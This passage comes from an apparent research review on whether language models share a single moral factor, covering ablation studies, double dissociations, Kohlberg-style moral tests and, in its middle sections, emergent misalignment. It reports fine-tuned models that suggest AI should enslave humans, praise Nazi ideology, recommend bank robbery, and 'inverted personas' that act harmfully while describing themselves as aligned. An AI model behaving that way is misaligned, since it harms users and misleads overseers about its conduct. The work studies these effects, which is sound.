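Removing the units that responded to one set of stories, about moral responsibility and intention, did not reliably damage theory of mind or pragmatics more than the control ablation did. The extra damage came mainly from removing units that responded to false-belief stories and economic games. This result does not support the idea that judging intentions in moral cases uses the same units as reasoning about beliefs elsewhere, but failing to find an effect is weak evidence that the units are separate.

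The study didn't test moral judgment after the ablations, but the same method could. If a model needs these units to use beliefs in moral judgment, removing them should make it harsher on accidents and more lenient on failed attempts to harm. Its ratings of harmless acts and successful attempts should hardly change.

### What would a double dissociation prove?

Even if one intervention stopped a model from noticing moral problems but left its judgment intact, and another did the reverse, this would not prove that the model has one part for noticing and another for judging.

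*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a small artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some patients with reading disorders have more trouble with abstract words, and others with concrete ones. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria) reports that one patient could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, while another could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Many psychologists would infer from this that separate systems handle the two kinds of word.

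The network reproduced both patterns without having such systems. Its designers had given concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, and a group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the right meaning. The network used both the clean-up units and the direct connections from the letters for both kinds of word, but it relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words, because their meanings were richer, and more on the direct connections for abstract words. Damage to the direct connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the clean-up connections hurt concrete words more.

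Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is partly about the word "module", since the two sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. That seems right. A double dissociation shows that performance depends on more than one thing, but those things needn't be the two abilities the researcher named. A language model could show a double dissociation between noticing and judging because the noticing tests use long prompts and the judging tests use short ones, and different parts of the model matter more for each length.

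Chance can also produce double dissociations. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) trained ten copies of an even simpler network, duplicated each ten times, and removed random connections between letters and meanings. Most of the 100 damaged networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. A researcher who saw only one network from each group would see a double dissociation, even though every network had the same kind of damage. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly attributes the apparent dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the two tails of a bell curve.

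Bullinaria found that most of these double dissociations disappear when random damage hits a larger network, in which no single unit matters much. Language models are far larger still, but researchers don't usually damage them at random. They search for the features or units with the most selective effects, and this brings back the problem that size would otherwise solve.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for sets of attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) whose removal would make the model talk like a person with a particular type of aphasia. The search succeeded in 15 of 22 attempts for Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and in 17 of 22 for Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

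These opposite-looking faults came from largely the same heads. When the search found lesions of both types for the same model and task, the two shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the overlap expected by chance. On new prompts, a lesion that had produced Broca-like speech in the story of Cinderella still damaged the model's language, but the lesions produced the intended type of fault in only one of 184 answers. The Cinderella results alone would have suggested that the model had separate circuits for grammar and meaning.

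Steering gave a different result in the same study. The directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were very similar, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, yet they had different effects on new prompts. At least one of two experts labeled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like after steering toward Broca's aphasia, compared with 13 of 77 after steering toward Wernicke's. For Wernicke-like answers, the counts were 9 of 76 and 44 of 77. Two abilities can therefore be adjusted separately even when they share most of their underlying mechanisms.

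A human component model can transfer to a language model without each component having its own location there, so overlapping machinery isn't evidence against transfer. A double dissociation on a single pair of tests is only weak evidence for transfer. It is more informative to check whether the pattern holds on tests that weren't used to find the intervention. Writing about patients, the cognitive scientist Nick Chater similarly argues that double dissociation can't reliably reveal mental structure as a general rule, and that researchers have to weigh each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

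### Controls for a moral lesion study

The first control is to match the severity of the interventions. The made-up scores below are for a model that originally scored 95% on both tasks.

| | Noticing a false record | Judging it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Mild intervention | 90 | 80 |
| Severe intervention | 40 | 60 |

A single shared resource could produce all four scores, even though the mild intervention seems to affect mainly judgment and the severe one mainly noticing. This would happen if noticing declined little under mild damage and then sharply under severe damage. Bullinaria calls this a resource artifact. The mildly damaged model's better scores on both tasks are a clue that this may be happening. If the researcher adjusted the interventions until the average scores were equal, and the patterns still differed, each model would beat the other on one task. A single resource can't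 explain that, as the case of Anna and Ben showed.

Scores also need room to move in both directions, and they had too little room on the deception items in Llama and on refusal in OLMo-3. Before intervening, a researcher should choose items on which the intact model scores in the middle of the range, then check that a strong prompt can change its answers.

Each component should be tested with several tasks. For noticing, these might include a false blood pressure entry in a nursing record, a skipped safety check in a factory log and an undisclosed conflict of interest in a grant review. The judging tasks should use the same cases at the same length, so that the two sets differ only in whether someone asks the moral question. The researcher should use some of the cases to find the intervention and the rest to test it. How common the cases are also matters, because in Bullinaria's simulations,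 items that appeared often in training withstood damage better. A lesion might therefore spare judgments about theft and impair judgments about grant reviews only because people write more about theft.

Every test of a targeted intervention should include random interventions of equal strength for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson reports that steering Llama along a direction for harm changed 23% of its moral verdicts. In a repeat of the test that compared it with random directions at matched strength, the harm direction changed no verdicts.

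Finally, the experiment needs more than one model. Roll and colleagues provide a good example, although they studied language, not morality. They lesioned seven kinds of component in five models from three families, compared components only at the same layer and severity, and checked the results with other random seeds and another ablation method. Damaging attention produced a slightly different mixture of errors from damaging the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, in all three families. Those models had about a billion parameters each. In a seven-billion-parameter model, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and differences appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. If a large model's moral judgment survives the loss of one part, other parts may be performing the same function.

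## Does training a model into one bad behavior corrupt its values in general?

Steering and ablation let a researcher choose which part of a model to change, whereas in fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of examples) the training process determines what changes. If training a model to do one bad thing also makes its behavior worse in unrelated areas, those areas probably have something in common inside the model. Several groups have observed this, and it is the best evidence for the hypothesis that a single moral factor underlies models' behavior.

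### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. None of the requests mentioned security. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

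Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?", and had an unmodified GPT-4o rate each answer for harm. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave violent advice. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

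The researchers had selected the eight questions, so the 20% rate overstates how far the damage spread. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

The most informative control kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to use in a security course. GPT-4o learned to write the flawed code but didn't become broadly misaligned, so learning the code alone can't have made the first model malicious. The assistant betrays an unsuspecting user only in the original training set, so Betley and colleagues suggest that its apparent intent causes the broad misalignment.

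This control needs more replication. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets, the versions trained on unexplained flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the versions trained on the course material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The effect may be too weak in a model of this size for the difference to appear. Nadaf also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open-weight models, although other groups have found it in several.

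### The argument for one moral factor

Training a model on insecure code changes both its disposition to warn users about flaws in their code and its disposition not to praise dictators. If the model stored these values separately, the training should change only the first, because fine-tuning changes a model only in ways that make the training answers more likely, and an opinion about dictators makes no difference to a piece of code. The two values must therefore depend on something shared, which must be easier to change through training than the first value alone.

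This is a good argument against the rulebook, but it doesn't show that the shared thing is a set of values. It could be the model's representation of who is speaking. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a theory called the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many kinds of character during pretraining, and post-training selects one of them as the assistant. Under this theory, bad training examples are evidence about which character the assistant is.

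A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Say the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious assistant is five times as likely as a decent but fallible one to hand over flawed code without comment. After $n$ such answers, the odds are

$$\frac{5^n}{1000}$$

which comes to about 16 to 1 after only six answers. If the user asked for the flaws, a decent assistant would supply them too. Each answer is then about equally likely from either character, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. Training doesn't have to carry out this calculation. It only has to favor whatever kind of speaker makes the examples more likely, and that kind of speaker brings along opinions about dictators.

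Much of the evidence fits this account. Betley and colleagues also found broad misalignment in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained, so the effect doesn't require the usual post-training. The training examples don't need to describe bad behavior either. In another experiment, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on number sequences that a model had written under instructions to be evil, though mainly when the questions had a similar format to the training data. Those sequences contained numbers with nasty associations, such as 666. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on a misaligned model's number sequences could still cause misalignment after such numbers were removed. This result fits the account less well, because it's hard to see how a list of harmless numbers could be evidence about its author's character.

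### Finding the shared part

Nadaf looked for a representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before anyone had trained it to misbehave. The model read the same response twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in activations therefore reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this with several descriptions in four domains, including coding and sports, and kept the four directions in each domain that captured most of the difference.

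The directions from different domains overlapped a good deal, averaging 0.51 on a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space. Two random sets would score about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, so the paper describes the overlap as 657 times the chance level. That multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because almost anything meaningful will beat chance in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Directions for writing style, which Nadaf found in the same way, overlapped at 0.80. Comparing the shared core for recklessness with the one for style is a more useful check. About 82% of the recklessness core lay outside the style core, so the recklessness core isn't just a tone of voice.

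Nadaf then tested whether this shared core causes misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the core from the model's activations throughout training kept the rate at 0.0%, while removing a random set of directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the core to the original model, without fine-tuning, also produced misaligned answers, and the rate rose to 45.4% as Nadaf added more of it. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

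This is strong evidence, because Nadaf fixed the directions before producing any misaligned model and then both increased and decreased the behavior. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt did the same kind of removal at two other model sizes, and that misalignment fell in both.

However, removing the core also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf accepts that the removal may have taken away the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all, not just its tendency to become one. The random directions also probably carried less of the model's normal activity than the core did, so removing them was a milder intervention. When Nadaf removed the core from a model that was already misaligned, only about 36% of the misalignment went away (95% interval 17% to 52%). The core seems important for acquiring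 a bad character in this model, but other parts must help to express it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in nine areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and every dataset caused broad misalignment. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

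The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and steered the model with each to see which caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and its activity perfectly separated the aligned versions from the misaligned ones. A search over so many features was bound to find some that cause bad answers, so the stronger evidence is that suppressing this one reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on different subjects.

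*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open-weight models, where steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to the features that caused misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. We would expect a model to learn what a malicious character is like from such stories.

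### The dark core of personality

Psychologists have found something similar in people. The three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) tend to occur together, and in 2018 Moshagen and colleagues proposed that they share a dark core. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, describe this core as a tendency to pursue one's own advantage while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others.

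To compare people with models, the researchers gave 318 adults a short questionnaire on the three traits, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas, and games involving risk or deception. Taking pleasure in other people's suffering was among the best predictors of dark traits. They then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on extreme answers to questionnaires about a single trait, using as few as 36 items, and tested them on the short questionnaire, which shares no items with the training sets. The table shows the change in average score from the original models on a five-point scale.

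| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Training on Machiavellian answers raised psychopathy more than Machiavellianism, which would not happen if the traits were separate in the models. Each number in the first row is almost exactly 1.2 times the number in the same column of the third row, so training on Machiavellian and on psychopathic answers seems to have caused the same change at two different strengths. Narcissism is a partial exception, because training on it raised narcissism more than we would expect from the other two rows. In the human sample, too, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism.

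The models' answers to the dilemmas suggest a change in their aversion to harm. Lulla and colleagues report how often the models accepted harm in congruent and incongruent dilemmas, and the process dissociation equations convert these rates into estimates of concern for outcomes ($U$) and aversion to harm ($D$).

| Trained on | Harm accepted (congruent, incongruent) | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
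| Nothing further | 22.3%, 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0%, 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Narcissism | 40.3%, 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2%, 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 44.3%, 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

$D$ fell sharply in all four cases, while $U$ stayed the same in two and fell somewhat in the other two. This resembles what Conway found in people with psychopathic and Machiavellian traits. This result is also more convincing than the steering experiment on dark traits, because here $U$ had room to fall. However, part of the fall in $D$ could be because the models became more willing to say yes to any proposed action.

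The resemblance to people has limits. Lulla and colleagues say that the models trained on narcissism match the human data because they lied more and claimed to understand others' feelings better. But in the human sample, the statistical model linking these measures to narcissism did slightly worse on new participants than guessing the average (a cross-validated $R^2$ of −0.09), so there may be no human pattern to match. Most of the other results are questionnaire answers from models trained on questionnaires. They show that a model's descriptions of itself change together, but earlier tests found that such descriptions predict models' behavior poorly.

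The dark core explains why people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on others, but it doesn't imply that teaching someone one vice, as fine-tuning does to a model, will give them the rest. An engineer whose employer makes her ship insecure code doesn't usually start praising dictators, and Hartshorne and May found only weak links between children's honesty in different situations. If emergent misalignment does come from a single factor, that factor links a model's behaviors more strongly than any factor psychologists have found in people.

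### Signs of more than one factor

As a control, Betley and colleagues compared the GPT-4o model that became misaligned after training on insecure code with a version trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant version didn't show the same malice when asked ordinary questions. The insecure-code version was malicious on those questions but typically still refused explicit harmful requests. This double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and having a benign character can't be explained by one simply being harder than the other, so a model's good conduct depends on at least two things.

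The misaligned models also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while the versions trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. The features that cause misalignment have partly separate effects too. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, but amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it less accurate. Several of these features concern sarcasm or fiction, so some of what the researchers count as misalignment may be closer to joking than to bad values.

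Misalignment is also uneven across questions. In Nadaf's main experiment, the misaligned model gave no bad answers to 25 of the 83 groups of questions, but gave bad answers nearly half the time to some others. A single factor could still explain this if some questions get bad answers only after a larger change in the model's character. A moderate change would then cause bad answers to only some questions. It would be harder for a single factor to explain why one training set caused bad answers to question A but not B, if another caused them to B but not A.

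Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some of the unevenness exists before the harmful training begins. A model's activations for each question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterward. They also raise the rival explanation that fine-tuning on almost anything may make a model forget some of its safety training and fall back on habits from pretraining. In support of this, they trained models on chemistry answers from a website where users vote on answers. The worst-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the best-rated ones also did to a lesser extent. It's hard to see how good chemistry answers could suggest to a model that their author is malicious.

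Forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation. Nadaf found that a model trained on harmless data from four domains gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% after training on the same amount of bad data. Wang and colleagues mostly reversed GPT-4o's misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, or a similar number of correct answers about health. If the first round of fine-tuning had erased GPT-4o's safety training, so few examples on unrelated subjects could hardly have restored it.

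### Models that act badly and describe themselves as good

If training on bad examples selects a malicious character, the model should also describe itself as malicious. Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each fine-tuned model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. They also showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give.

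Three versions, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice, picked the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. The other three, trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice, also gave harmful answers but picked the aligned system every time. Weckauff and colleagues call these three "inverted personas". The version trained on insecure code claimed its harmless answers as its own 97% of the time, but its harmful ones only 14% of the time.

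The measure of harm makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. It counts a question as harmful if the worst of ten answers was harmful, and by this measure the version trained on insecure code scored 65%. If every question had the same chance $p$ of getting a harmful answer on each try, the expected score would be

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which equals 65% when $p$ is only about 10%. A model that behaves well nine times out of ten isn't being absurd when it describes itself as aligned. The versions trained on legal and security advice are harder to excuse, since they scored 92% and 97%. These results don't fit a single character that governs both conduct and self-description, and a preliminary analysis suggests that the two have nearly perpendicular directions in the models' activations. But all six versions did rate themselves as more misaligned than the original model did, so self-description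 may have changed in the same direction everywhere, only by too little in three of them to change the choice between two systems.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 100 different roles, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Its answers also became less consistent. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of role and question, its ratings varied by at least four points on a six-point scale across ten attempts, compared with two combinations after training on secure code.

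Much of this comes from fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o also chose extreme ratings 48% of the time after training on secure code, and on average across four models, training on secure code reduced consistency about four fifths as much as training on insecure code. The ratings that models gave without a role are more telling. Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models rated them low when playing a toxic character. A simple switch to a villain would not produce that pattern. The models may have kept the habit of giving respectable answers to questionnaires, or their answers may no longer reflect a single character.

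### Bad character or lost moral ability?

"One moral factor" could mean a factor of character, which would govern what a model tends to do (for instance, whether it looks after the user's interests or exploits them), or a factor of moral ability, which would govern how well it can tell right from wrong. Emergent misalignment is evidence mainly about character, because most of the tests record what a model says or recommends when nobody has asked it for a moral judgment. In the case of the false blood pressure entry, a misaligned model might help to cover up the entry even though it can recognize that this endangers the patient.

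Several findings suggest that the ability to make moral judgments mostly survives. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU in any of the four models they trained on insecure code, though they used only 228 questions and the estimates for two models fell by about 2.3 percentage points. The quick recovery in the OpenAI experiments is also evidence, since about 120 examples of secure code can restore a tendency but can't teach a model ethics. The inverted personas support this too, because a model can't consistently disown its harmful answers and claim its harmless ones unless it can tell them apart. However, when Weckauff and colleagues asked the models to rate how harmful their own answers were, the models rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high. That could be a loss of judgment, but any noisy rater would make the same errors.

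A direct test would ask a model for moral verdicts before and after harmful fine-tuning. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a callous model might call fewer things wrong without being worse at telling them apart. The usual solution is to calculate

$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

where hits are the share of wrong acts that the model calls wrong, false alarms are the share of acceptable acts that it calls wrong, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Made-up results for three models show what this adds.

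| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.6 |
| More permissive afterward | 60% | 1% | 80% | 2.6 |
| Less discerning afterward | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 |

The permissive model's character has changed, in that it condemns a third fewer of the wrong acts, but it distinguishes right from wrong as well as before.

A malicious model might also give false verdicts on purpose, which would lower $d'$ without any loss of ability. Researchers could therefore ask it to predict how a panel of experienced nurses would judge each case, and compare its predictions with the nurses' actual judgments. If only the model's character has changed, these predictions should be about as accurate as before, unless it also lies about them. Costa and Vicente's results complicate this test, because a model that has trouble keeping characters apart may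 be worse at predicting other people's judgments even if its own are intact. Researchers would also need to test equally difficult non-moral predictions, such as which treatment the nurses would choose, to see whether the loss was specifically moral.

Retraining could also help distinguish a change in character from a loss of moral ability. After harmful fine-tuning, a researcher could train the model on a few hundred correct answers about car maintenance and then repeat all the tests. If only its character had changed, its conduct and verdicts should both recover. If it had lost moral ability, it might become polite and well-meaning again but still misjudge difficult cases. Wang and colleagues found a related difference between general character and a particular habit. Retraining the misaligned GPT-4o on either secure code or correct health advice made it behave much better overall, but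 the version retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code.

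## Do language models acquire moral abilities in the order that children do?

Fine-tuning shows which traits change together in a finished model. The order in which a model first acquires its abilities provides different evidence. If models had the same moral components as people, and later components built on earlier ones, models might acquire them in the same order as children. Children usually condemn failed attempts to harm before they learn to excuse accidents. Most researchers who make this comparison use Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development.

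### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas and paid more attention to their reasons than to their choices. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Someone could defend either choice with reasoning from any of six stages, which Kohlberg grouped into three levels. The table shows how a nurse at each stage might explain why she reported the false blood pressure entry.

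| Level | Stage | Main concern | The nurse's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | "I'd be in trouble if they found out I knew." |
| | 2 | Self-interest and exchange | "She has never covered for me." |
| Conventional | 3 | Approval and relationships | "My team would think badly of me if I kept quiet." |
| | 4 | Law, rules and social order | "The rules require true records, and a ward can't run without rules." |
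| Postconventional | 5 | Rights and fair agreements | "Patients accept treatment on the understanding that their records are true." |
| | 6 | Universal principles | "Nobody's life should be at risk to spare someone else trouble, whatever the rules say." |

Kohlberg claimed that people go through the stages in this order without skipping any, although many never reach the last ones. Each stage is supposed to reorganize the thinking of the stage before it. A fixed order is a stronger claim than saying that older people give more abstract reasons on average, because it implies that nobody can reach stage 5 without first reasoning at stage 4.

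Critics argue that Kohlberg's scale favors individualistic cultures and is biased by gender. A woman who thinks hard about what she owes her family may score at stage 3, while someone who recites a principle scores at stage 6. People also reason at different stages about different dilemmas. Partly for this reason, Rest and colleagues described development as a gradual change in how often a person uses each kind of reasoning, rather than as a climb from one stage to the next.

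The most important objection for language models is that people often reach a verdict by intuition and find reasons for it afterward. A person's stage may then describe how well they justify their judgments more than how they make them, which matters for language models because they are very good at producing justifications.

### Turning rankings into a score

The Defining Issues Test avoids the need to interpret interviews. After each dilemma, the respondent reads 12 considerations, rates how important each one is, and ranks the top four. The usual score, the P-score, measures how much weight the respondent gives to considerations from stages 5 and 6:

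$$P = 10\,(4s_1 + 3s_2 + 2s_3 + s_4)$$

Here $s_1$ is 1 if the top-ranked consideration belongs to stage 5 or 6 and 0 otherwise, and $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ are defined the same way for the next three. Suppose someone's top four come from stages 4, 5, 3 and 6, in that order. The second and fourth count, so the score is 10 × (3 + 1) = 40. Ranking the same four with the stage 5 and 6 considerations first would give 10 × (4 + 3) = 70. The final score is the average over several dilemmas.

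*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites typical human scores of about 20 in junior high school, 30 in senior high school, 40 to 46 among college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 among graduate students. Three or four of the 12 considerations in each dilemma belong to stages 5 and 6, so ranking all 12 at random would give a score of about 30. A score of 30 could therefore reflect either the moral reasoning of a typical senior high school student or random ranking.

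### Size, pretraining and post-training

"Development" in a language model could refer to any of three changes. One is an increase in size, but a small model never turns into a large one.

Researchers can also follow a single model through pretraining using checkpoints, which are copies its developer saved along the way. This is the closest parallel to childhood, because the same model changes over time. However, a model may read fairy tales and philosophy journals in the same batch of text, whereas children hear fairy tales years before they could read philosophy.

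The third is post-training, which developers carry out in steps, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The developer chooses what the model learns first, so the order of learning is weak evidence of whether one ability depends on another.

Comparisons between finished models usually mix the effects of size, amount of training data, and post-training, because newer models tend to have more of all three.

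### Language models on Kohlberg's scale

In 2023 Tanmay and colleagues gave the Defining Issues Test to seven models, using five of its original dilemmas and four new ones that couldn't have appeared in the training data. GPT-3 scored 29.84, close to the 30.56 expected from random rankings. GPT-4 scored 55.68, in the range of graduate students. The other five scored roughly the same as average adults.

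GPT-3 wasn't reasoning like a teenager, although the progression across models looks like growing up. It often ranked the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 highest, regardless of their content. The progression among the other models was uneven. Llama 2 Chat outscored the larger GPT-3.5, and a later version of ChatGPT scored slightly below an earlier one. On two of the nine dilemmas, no model beat random ranking. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

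Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, repeated the test with three of the models in five more languages. Scores were much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and ChatGPT did no better in Hindi than random ranking. Scores seemed to be higher in languages with more text available for training. A stage of moral development shouldn't depend on the language of the question. The models may have understood the Hindi dilemmas poorly, and the researchers machine-translated the answers back into English, which could have introduced errors.

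*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the 2026 analysis of 13 models, collected more than 600 free-form responses to six dilemmas, including Heinz's. Other language models then assigned each response to a stage.

| Stage | Models' responses | Typical adults, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Average stages for individual models ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17. Differences between prompts were small and not statistically significant. The average was 5.20 when the researchers just asked for an answer, 5.48 when they told the model to reason step by step, and 5.61 when they told it to answer as a moral philosopher.

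The exact percentages are doubtful. In the same paper's breakdown by model, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout gave stage 4 responses, at about 11% each. That would be less than 2% of all responses, not the reported 10%. The human column is also weak, because the researchers attribute it partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and didn't measure Kohlberg's stages. But the main finding probably holds, because most of the models' responses are at stages 5 and 6 in every version of the results.

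The smallest model is already near the top of Kohlberg's stages, which counts against the idea that models climb them as they get larger. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with average stage. The researchers call this significant, but with 13 models a two-sided test requires a correlation of about 0.56. The study can't show whether models pass through the lower stages during pretraining, because it tested only models that had finished both pretraining and post-training.

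### Where high-stage language could come from

A model that learns to predict text learns how people write about moral dilemmas, and this differs from how people reason about them. Suppose that 20% of adults reason at stages 5 and 6, as in the table, and that they write ten times as much about moral questions as everyone else does. That isn't far-fetched, given who writes philosophy, court judgments and newspaper columns. Their share of the text would be

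$$\frac{0.20 \times 10}{0.20 \times 10 + 0.80 \times 1} = 0.71$$

A model that only imitated this text would give high-stage answers 71% of the time without having passed through any stages. The Heinz dilemma is a special case because textbooks print it with sample answers for each stage.

Post-training could then increase the share, since the people who rate a model's answers may prefer ones that mention dignity and rights. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* treats post-training as the main cause and calls the result "moral ventriloquism", but the evidence for this ranking is thin. The paper uses Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, as a partial control, which it says had less moral post-training and a lower average stage. But the Coder model averaged 5.33, above the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to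 test the same models before post-training.

As another check, the Defining Issues Test includes some meaningless items among its 12 considerations, and a careful respondent should rate these low. A model that favored anything that sounded impressive might choose one of them.

A model could learn high-stage language from text and still reason with it, since people also learn to talk about rights from books and teachers. It matters more whether the stated reasons affect what the model chooses. The researchers tested this by comparing each response's stage with the action it recommended, and found a fairly strong association overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models often gave high-stage reasons for actions the researchers classed as stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

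The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and consider it incoherent, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. The paper's charts sort actions into rule-breaking and rule-following, and treat rule-breaking as the principled choice. In the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, nearly all responses followed the rule. But a doctor can have a stage 5 reason to be honest, which is that patients have a right to decide about their own treatment. Some of the "decoupled" responses may therefore be coherent. A fairer test would change a fact that the model's stated reason depends on and check whether its choice changes too. For example, a model that recommends honesty because the patient has a right to decide should reconsider if the patient has asked not to be told.

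### Moral content early in pretraining

Checkpoints allow a more direct look at development. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations at each of 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, using the same method as for the finished model. The checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps of pretraining.

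The probe for authority reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer by step 1,000, followed by care and fairness at step 2,000 and sanctity, loyalty and liberty at step 3,000. This order is weak evidence of a developmental sequence because each probe had only 16 test sentences. At step 1,000, the authority probe got 16 right and the care probe got 14. A probe with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 16 right only 44% of the time, so which foundation reaches 100% first is largely a matter of chance. Reblitz-Richardson therefore draws no conclusion from the order.

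A second comparison seemed to show a clearer sequence. The table shows when each of four kinds of probe first averaged 70% accuracy across the layers, and how well a simple classifier could do the same task from the words alone.

| What the probe had to detect | First step at 70% | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive or negative tone | 2,000 | 80% |
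| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 6,000 | 59% |

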